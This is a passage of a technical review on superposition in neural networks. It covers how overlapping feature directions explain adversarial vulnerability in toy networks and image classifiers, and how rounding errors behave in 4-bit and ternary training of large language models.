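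Words about the Beatles show reinforcement and filtering working together. The network reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only input word, but in real text the R² was above 0.5. In 81% of the test texts containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. The bias and ReLU helped suppress false readings when similar words appeared without it.

Most words needed this filtering. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder reached an R² of at least 0.5 for 522 overlapping words, all among the most frequent. Another 4,073 words reached that threshold only with a nonlinear decoder. Mutual support therefore occurred in this network, but it usually supplemented filtering rather than replacing it.

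A circle alone does not prove that a network has exploited correlations. Networks trained on modular addition also arrange numbers in a circle, because they compute with sines and cosines. This happened in Prieto and colleagues' network even though the numbers were uncorrelated, since each pair appeared only once in the data. The word network is also very simple, since it only has to reproduce its input. Its results show only that correlations can cause the clusters and circles found in language models.

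### How an attacker can align the overlaps

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give a wrong answer, although the right answer has not changed. In images, the change is often too small for a person to see. Superposition may explain why such small changes work, because an attacker can make many small overlaps between features push the network's reading of one feature in the same direction.

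Suppose an attacker may change all n feature values, as long as the list of changes has a length of at most ε. To raise the reading of feature i as much as possible, the attacker should change each feature in proportion to its overlap with feature i. If the directions have length 1, the reading then rises by

ε √[(wᵢ · w₁)² + … + (wᵢ · wₙ)²] = ε/√Cᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the feature's capacity. Without superposition this is just ε. With evenly spread directions it is ε√(n/m), so the squared error it causes grows in proportion to the number of features per dimension.

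If 100,000 features share 4,096 dimensions and each overlap has the typical size of 1/64, changing every feature by 0.001 can raise one reading by about 1.6 when every change has the right sign. If the signs are random, the reading typically moves by 0.005. This is why a network can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail on a much smaller designed change.

Elhage and colleagues applied attacks of this kind to their small networks. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They also noted compelling explanations of adversarial examples that do not involve superposition.

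In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a more standard attack, which follows the slope of the network's error. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip when the features formed opposite pairs, in which each feature overlaps with only one other. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition.

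### Controls with known right answers

Both studies increased superposition by making the features rarer, which also changes the inputs. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) designed a task that allows stricter controls in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. The input contains evidence for n classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must pass this evidence through m dimensions. They could recalculate the right answer after any change to the input, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the right one.

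The best attack for moving the network from class s towards class t changes the evidence for each class c in proportion to

w_c · (w_t − w_s).

An attack from one class to another can also change the evidence for a third class that seems irrelevant. Suppose classes 1 and 2 lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1). If class 3 lies along (0.71, 0.71), an attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 lies along (0.71, −0.71) instead, the attack reduces its evidence by more than it changes the evidence for either of the other two. Both arrangements use two dimensions, so the number of dimensions cannot explain the difference.

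A standard search found attacks that closely matched this formula. Their average cosine similarity to the predicted attack was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions.

When every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The researchers also forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the other classes then left its evidence unchanged. In a further control, they varied the number of classes and dimensions separately and measured accuracy under attack:

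| Classes per dimension | Two dimensions | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% (2 classes) | 92.0% (5 classes) |
| 2 | 75.8% (4 classes) | 87.2% (10 classes) |
| 3 | 31.0% (6 classes) | 59.0% (15 classes) |
| 4 | 11.1% (8 classes) | 33.5% (20 classes) |

Adding classes also gives an attacker more wrong answers to aim for, but this cannot be the main reason robustness declined, because ten classes in five dimensions were far more robust than eight classes in two. So crowding causes vulnerability in this task.

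The task also suggests why an attack on one network often works on another. Correlations in the training data influence which directions overlap, so networks trained on the same data can learn similar overlaps. Only 5% of attacks transferred to a network trained from a different random start when the evidence for different classes was independent. When the classes were arranged in a cycle and each tended to occur with its neighbours, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. Attacks can transfer even if one network's arrangement is a rotated copy of the other's, because rotation leaves all the dot products unchanged.

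### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers to classify images from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They inserted a narrow layer before the final classification and attacked the networks by changing each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 255. For each attack, they compared the change in the uninvolved classes' scores with the change predicted from the overlaps in the last layer.

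| Dimensions | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Correlation with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

In the narrowest layer, the overlaps predicted the side effects of an attack very well. Widening the last layer from two dimensions to ten removed most of its superposition, since each class could then have its own dimension, and the average overlap fell from 0.61 to 0.12. But the networks were almost equally easy to fool at every width.

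Stevinson and colleagues argue that vulnerability is not simply a result of low capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images improved with width while accuracy under attack stayed flat. This is reasonable, but the flat accuracy also shows that these classifiers have some other weakness, perhaps superposition in earlier layers or something unrelated to superposition. The researchers therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

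A layer can also become crowded without a designed bottleneck. When the researchers removed the narrow layer and increased weight decay, the activations varied mainly along 6 directions instead of 29, and the correlation with the predicted attack rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay, which made related words reinforce each other in the WikiText network, may therefore also give attackers more overlap to exploit.

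### Does robust training reduce superposition?

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to attacks, training them to resist attacks might reduce superposition. *Adversarial training* adds attacked inputs, labelled with the right answers, to the training data. In Gorton and Lewis's small networks, it reduced the number of features per dimension, and average interference was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in an adversarially trained one.

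They also examined versions of the image classifier ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately with the same number of active entries. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but the measure is indirect, because activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, even if their features overlapped just as much.

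*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that robust networks store fewer features because they drop those that an attack can easily corrupt. To test this, Elimadi trained small networks on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, whose values were 30 times smaller. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. The result is clear but unsurprising, because the permitted attack was about five to seven times as large as the highest value a weak feature could take. Elimadi also chose a range of sparsity in which robust networks consistently drop more features than ordinary ones.

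Other experiments found that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number of features from the entries of a sparse autoencoder. They calculated each entry's share pᵢ of the total activation and then

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

If four entries have equal shares, F is 4. If three entries have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, F is about 2.8. Dividing F by the number of units gives a measure of superposition.

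Adversarial training increased F on two-class tasks, sometimes doubling it, but reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. The effect also depended on network size. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with 8 units lost features, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network without spare capacity must lose some features.

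This could reconcile the findings. Gorton and Lewis trained small networks with five features for every dimension, and ImageNet has a thousand classes, so both of their tests may involve networks with little spare capacity. However, the studies also measure different things. F depends on how evenly activity is spread over the dictionary's entries, not on how much their directions overlap, so a robust network could have a higher F without more interference. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only to compare networks analysed in the same way, because its value depends on the autoencoder.

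### What is missing for large networks

No one has yet shown how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of a large network. Gorton and Lewis point out that researchers have no method for changing superposition in a real network and measuring the effect on its robustness, so they could only change robustness and look for signs of a change in superposition. This does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

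Attacked images did activate more dictionary entries in ResNet-18. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work through many small overlaps. But any change that produces unusual activations might have this effect, and a weaker attack barely raised the number.

The predictions of Stevinson and colleagues depend on knowing the feature directions, which can be read from the weights in a classifier's last layer but not in its middle layers. The researchers only conjecture that the mechanism also operates in very large models. A decisive test would reduce the overlap between features in the middle layers of a large model, keep its features and accuracy the same, and measure how much harder the model becomes to fool. This would require a much more reliable way to identify features than current sparse autoencoders provide.

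## What happens when the numbers themselves are rounded

Researchers can make a network less precise by storing its numbers with fewer bits. This tests fairly directly whether errors average out, because each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of products. If the rounding errors in those products mostly cancel, the network should keep working with very coarse numbers.

A number stored with b bits can take at most 2ᵇ values. The usual 4-bit format for training offers 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with either sign. To store other numbers, software divides a block of them by a scale factor that turns the largest into 6, then rounds each result to the nearest available value. For the block 0.9, −0.3, 0.2 and 1.5, the scale factor is 0.25. Dividing by it gives 3.6, −1.2, 0.8 and 6, which round to 4, −1, 1 and 6. These stand for 1.0, −0.25, 0.25 and 1.5. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's version of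 this format, 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes about 4.5 bits.

Suppose a sum has 4,096 terms, each with a rounding error of typical size e. If the errors are independent and average to zero, the total error is about √4,096 × e = 64e. If they all have the same sign, it is about 4,096e.

Whether an error of 64e is small depends on the terms in the sum. If they all have the same sign and a size of about 1, their sum is about 4,096, and its relative error is 64 times smaller than that of a single term. If their signs are random, the sum is about 64, and its relative error is no better than that of a single term. Averaging therefore reduces the relative error when the terms have the same sign, as they do when a unit reads an active feature along its direction.

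In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 64 active features, a typical activation is about 0.125. Rounding the activations to 16 evenly spaced values between −0.5 and 0.5 gives each an error of about 0.019. If these errors are independent, they shift the reading of a feature by about 0.019. This is far less than the interference of 0.125, so the total error rises only to 0.126. But if every rounding error had the same sign as the matching component of the feature direction, the reading would shift by about 1.2, which is more than the signal.

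The running total needs more precision than the terms added to it. In the 4-bit format, adding 0.5 to 6 would still give 6, so small terms would be lost. NVIDIA's chips multiply 4-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits.

### Counting bits

Shi and colleagues give a simple limit on what rounded activations can hold. If m numbers lie between −R and R, and values closer together than δ are indistinguishable, there are at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ different patterns. That corresponds to

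m log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits.

An activation rounded to one of 16 values holds up to 4 bits, so 4,096 activations hold up to 16,384 bits. Specifying which 64 of a million features are active takes about 980 bits, or 6% of that total, because there are about 2⁹⁸⁰ possible sets. Even one bit per activation would provide about four times the bits needed.

However, this calculation shows only that there are enough patterns to give each set of features its own. It allows any assignment of patterns to sets, including an arbitrary lookup table, but a network forms its pattern by adding up feature directions. Two different sets can have the same sum, as in the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, and more precision does not help a decoder tell them apart. Even when all the sums differ, recovering the features from them may take more dimensions or a more complicated decoder, as the section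 on recovery widths explained.

### Training in four bits

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. Its loss stayed within 1% of an 8-bit version's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse on programming, scoring 56.7% against 59.5%, though the researchers suspect the gap is partly noise.

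Later work trained larger models or achieved smaller gaps. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), also from NVIDIA, reports 4-bit training of a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared several 4-bit methods and combined the best parts in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Ant Group used a different set of 4-bit values in *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining*.

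| Source | Parameters | Loss above the more precise version |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | slightly over 1.5% (against 8 bits) |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | under 1.2% (against 16 bits) |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | under 0.81% (against 16 bits) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 124 billion | 1.39% (against 16 bits) |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | under 0.4% (against short 16-bit runs) |

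The last figure is not fully comparable because nobody trained the 550-billion-parameter model in 16 bits from the start. NVIDIA instead switched copies of it to 16 bits at three points during training and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. This shows how much the switch reduces the loss, but not what loss a full 16-bit run would have reached.

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that the gap shrinks as models grow. Averaging could explain this, because wider layers sum more terms, but large models also differ from small ones in other ways. The gap did not shrink steadily with size in Zhao and colleagues' long runs, however.

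A small gap in loss may not matter much in practice. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), switching to 8 bits late in training improved the loss but produced no lasting gain on any test. Rounding a finished model can also have little effect on its test scores. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of two models on twelve tests. For one of the models, the changes ranged from a drop of 2.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.9, with an average drop of 0.2.

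The NVIDIA models all use 4 bits in most layers but keep 16 bits in about 15% of them, mostly at the end of the network, and in some especially sensitive parts. The training software also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because a training step usually changes a weight by far less than the distance between adjacent 4-bit values. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4 bits in every layer of their 8-billion-parameter model, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens, even with their best method. They conclude that reducing rounding errors further would not be enough, because some layers need numbers that the format cannot represent well.

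### Weights with three values

Some models restrict most of their weights to −1, 0 and +1, multiplied by a shared scale factor. If the three values are equally likely, each weight takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits to store. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026) examined 29 such models, with up to 235 billion parameters, in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*. Zeros made up 30% to 51% of the weights. If a fraction z of the weights are zero, using one bit to mark whether each weight is zero and a second bit for the sign of each nonzero weight takes an average of 2 − z bits per weight. For the model with the most zeros, this is 1.485 bits. They measured storage and speed, not accuracy.

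*The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) contains the clearest early comparison of accuracy. A three-valued model with 3 billion parameters averaged 50.2% on a set of tests, while an ordinary model of the same size averaged 49.7% and used 3.55 times as much memory.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, trained a larger model, with 2 billion three-valued weights and 8-bit activations, on 4 trillion tokens. It averaged 54.2 on 16 tests, compared with 55.2 for the ordinary model Qwen2.5 1.5B, and its weights took up 0.4 gigabytes, compared with Qwen's 2.6. It was better at grade-school mathematics but clearly worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (53.2% against 60.3%). The models differ in size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rounding.

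Rounding a model's weights to three values after training works much less well than training with rounded weights. On eleven tests, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters converted to three values averaged 49.8, while the much smaller model of Ma and colleagues averaged 60.7. A rough calculation suggests why. If weights follow a normal distribution, the best three-valued rounding leaves an error about 44% as large as a typical weight. In sums whose terms have random signs, the relative error stays at about 44% however many terms there are. Training with rounded weights can instead produce combinations of weights whose sums are accurate. The success of three-valued models is therefore evidence of how well training adapts to coarse weights, and only partly evidence of averaging.

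Very small models may have less capacity to adapt to rounding. OpenBMB, a Chinese developer, trained a family of three-valued models. According to AI-Radar's *BitCPM-CANN*, those with 1 to 8 billion parameters kept 95.7% to 97.2% of the performance of their ordinary counterparts, while one with 0.5 billion kept 90.1%.

### Outlier coordinates and rotation

Coarse rounding fails when one number in a block is much larger than the rest. If the 1.5 in the first example were 30, the scale factor would be 5, and 0.9, −0.3 and 0.2 would all round to zero. Language models do have a few very large activation coordinates. In 2022 Dettmers and colleagues kept those coordinates in 16 bits and rounded the others to 8. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) credits this method with making 8-bit language models possible without a loss of performance.

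Another remedy is to rotate the activations before rounding. Rotating the weights in the same way leaves the dot products between weights and activations unchanged. The usual choice is a *Hadamard transform*, which computes each new coordinate by adding or subtracting all the old ones with equal weight. Flipping some signs at random first makes it unlikely that outliers match the transform's sign pattern and stay concentrated in a few coordinates.

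Suppose one of 16 activations is 16 and the others are 1 or −1. With 15 evenly spaced values from −16 to 16, the steps are about 2.3 wide, so the small activations all round to zero. After the transform, the outlier contributes 4 or −4 to every coordinate and the others together add about 1, so the largest coordinate is around 6. The steps are now about 0.86 wide, and the typical rounding error is 0.25. Rotating back does not change the size of the error, so the small activations stay close to 1 or −1.

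In the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss got worse when NVIDIA removed the transform from the calculation of weight updates. Transforms over 16 numbers worked better than those over 4 and about as well as those over 128.

Rotation can also backfire if the available values do not suit the result. The standard 4-bit values are close together near zero and far apart near 6, which works well for many small numbers and a few large ones. Rotation produces many medium-sized numbers instead. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on activations with strong outliers. Converted from decibels, their results give the squared rounding error as a share of the squared activations:

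| | Standard values | Evenly spaced values |
|---|---|---|
| Before rotation | 0.65% | 1.01% |
| After rotation | 1.00% | 0.48% |

### Errors that lean one way

The uneven spacing also biases the errors. All scaled numbers between 3.5 and 5 round to 4. If they are spread evenly over that range, their average is 4.25, so rounding lowers them by 0.25 on average. A sum of 4,096 such numbers falls short by about 1,024. Evenly spaced values avoid this because the range that rounds to each value is symmetric around it.

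Zhao and colleagues call this *shrinkage bias* and argue that it compounds from layer to layer. If 100 successive operations each lost 1% of the signal, about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) would remain. Real transformers probably lose less, because they rescale their activations and let signals bypass layers through the residual stream.

With evenly spaced values and more rotation, the loss gap of their 124-billion-parameter model fell from 1.73% to 1.39%. They made both changes at once, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from removing the bias.

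Qiu and Yao (2025) traced a training failure step by step in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*. For over two years, people training GPT-2 with flash attention, a memory-saving way of computing attention, had reported that the loss could suddenly explode after several thousand steps. The numbers were in bfloat16, which is far more precise than any 4-bit format.

Attention adds up vectors from earlier tokens, each multiplied by a weight. Tokens that tie for the highest score all get a weight of exactly 1 before a final division. In some coordinates, the numbers being added were mostly negative. The sum of two such bfloat16 numbers often needs one more digit than the format has, which puts it exactly halfway between two available values. The small negative contributions of other tokens then push it past the halfway point, so it rounds to the more negative value. In one example,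 a sum of −4.7040 became −4.71875. When the sum needed no extra digit, rounding only dropped the small contributions, which gave a much smaller error in the opposite direction, so the errors were negative on average.

An error of 0.3% is harmless by itself. But through the weight updates, the biased sums pushed the weights in similar directions across different tokens and training steps. The errors accumulated until the weights grew abnormally large and training collapsed. The failure came from a single layer, and computing the biased sum in 32 bits was enough to prevent it.

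Qiu and Yao also found a fix that keeps the lower precision. When scores tie, they change the scaling so that every weight is below 1, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic. With this change, a small GPT-2 model trained stably for 600,000 steps. They studied only one type of failure in GPT-2, but their controlled changes make the explanation convincing. Their explanation and the successes of 4-bit training suggest that the direction of rounding errors can matter more than their size.

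### Stochastic rounding

A more general way to remove bias is *stochastic rounding*, which rounds a number up or down at random, with the closer value more likely. For example, 2.3 becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.7, so the average result is 2.3. Rounding to the nearest value would always give 2. If 4,096 copies of 2.3 are each rounded to the nearest value and then added, the total is 1,229 too low. With independent stochastic rounding, the typical error is only about 29.

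Stochastic rounding makes each individual result less accurate, though. With evenly spaced values, its average squared error is double that of rounding to the nearest value. It is therefore most useful where a network averages over many roundings, as it does with *gradients*, which specify how to change each weight during training. Training adds up gradients over many tokens and thousands of steps, so random errors largely cancel while biased ones build up.

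NVIDIA's experiments fit this account. The 12-billion-parameter model needed stochastic rounding of its gradients to train properly, but rounding weights and activations this way in the forward pass was harmful. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that rotation also reduces the variance that stochastic rounding adds.

Agrusa and colleagues used MS-EDEN, which removes the bias with less loss of accuracy. It rotates the gradients at random, rounds them, and then slightly adjusts each block's scale factor to correct the bias on average. Replacing stochastic rounding with this method, along with better scale factors for other numbers, gave the largest single improvement in their comparison.

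Random rounding also needs fresh random patterns, because reusing the same one can make the errors line up again. Agrusa and colleagues drew new patterns more often and used different random rotations on different groups of chips. This reduced the loss gap by a further 0.028 percentage points, but repeated runs of an earlier method differed by up to 0.06%, so the gain could be due to chance.
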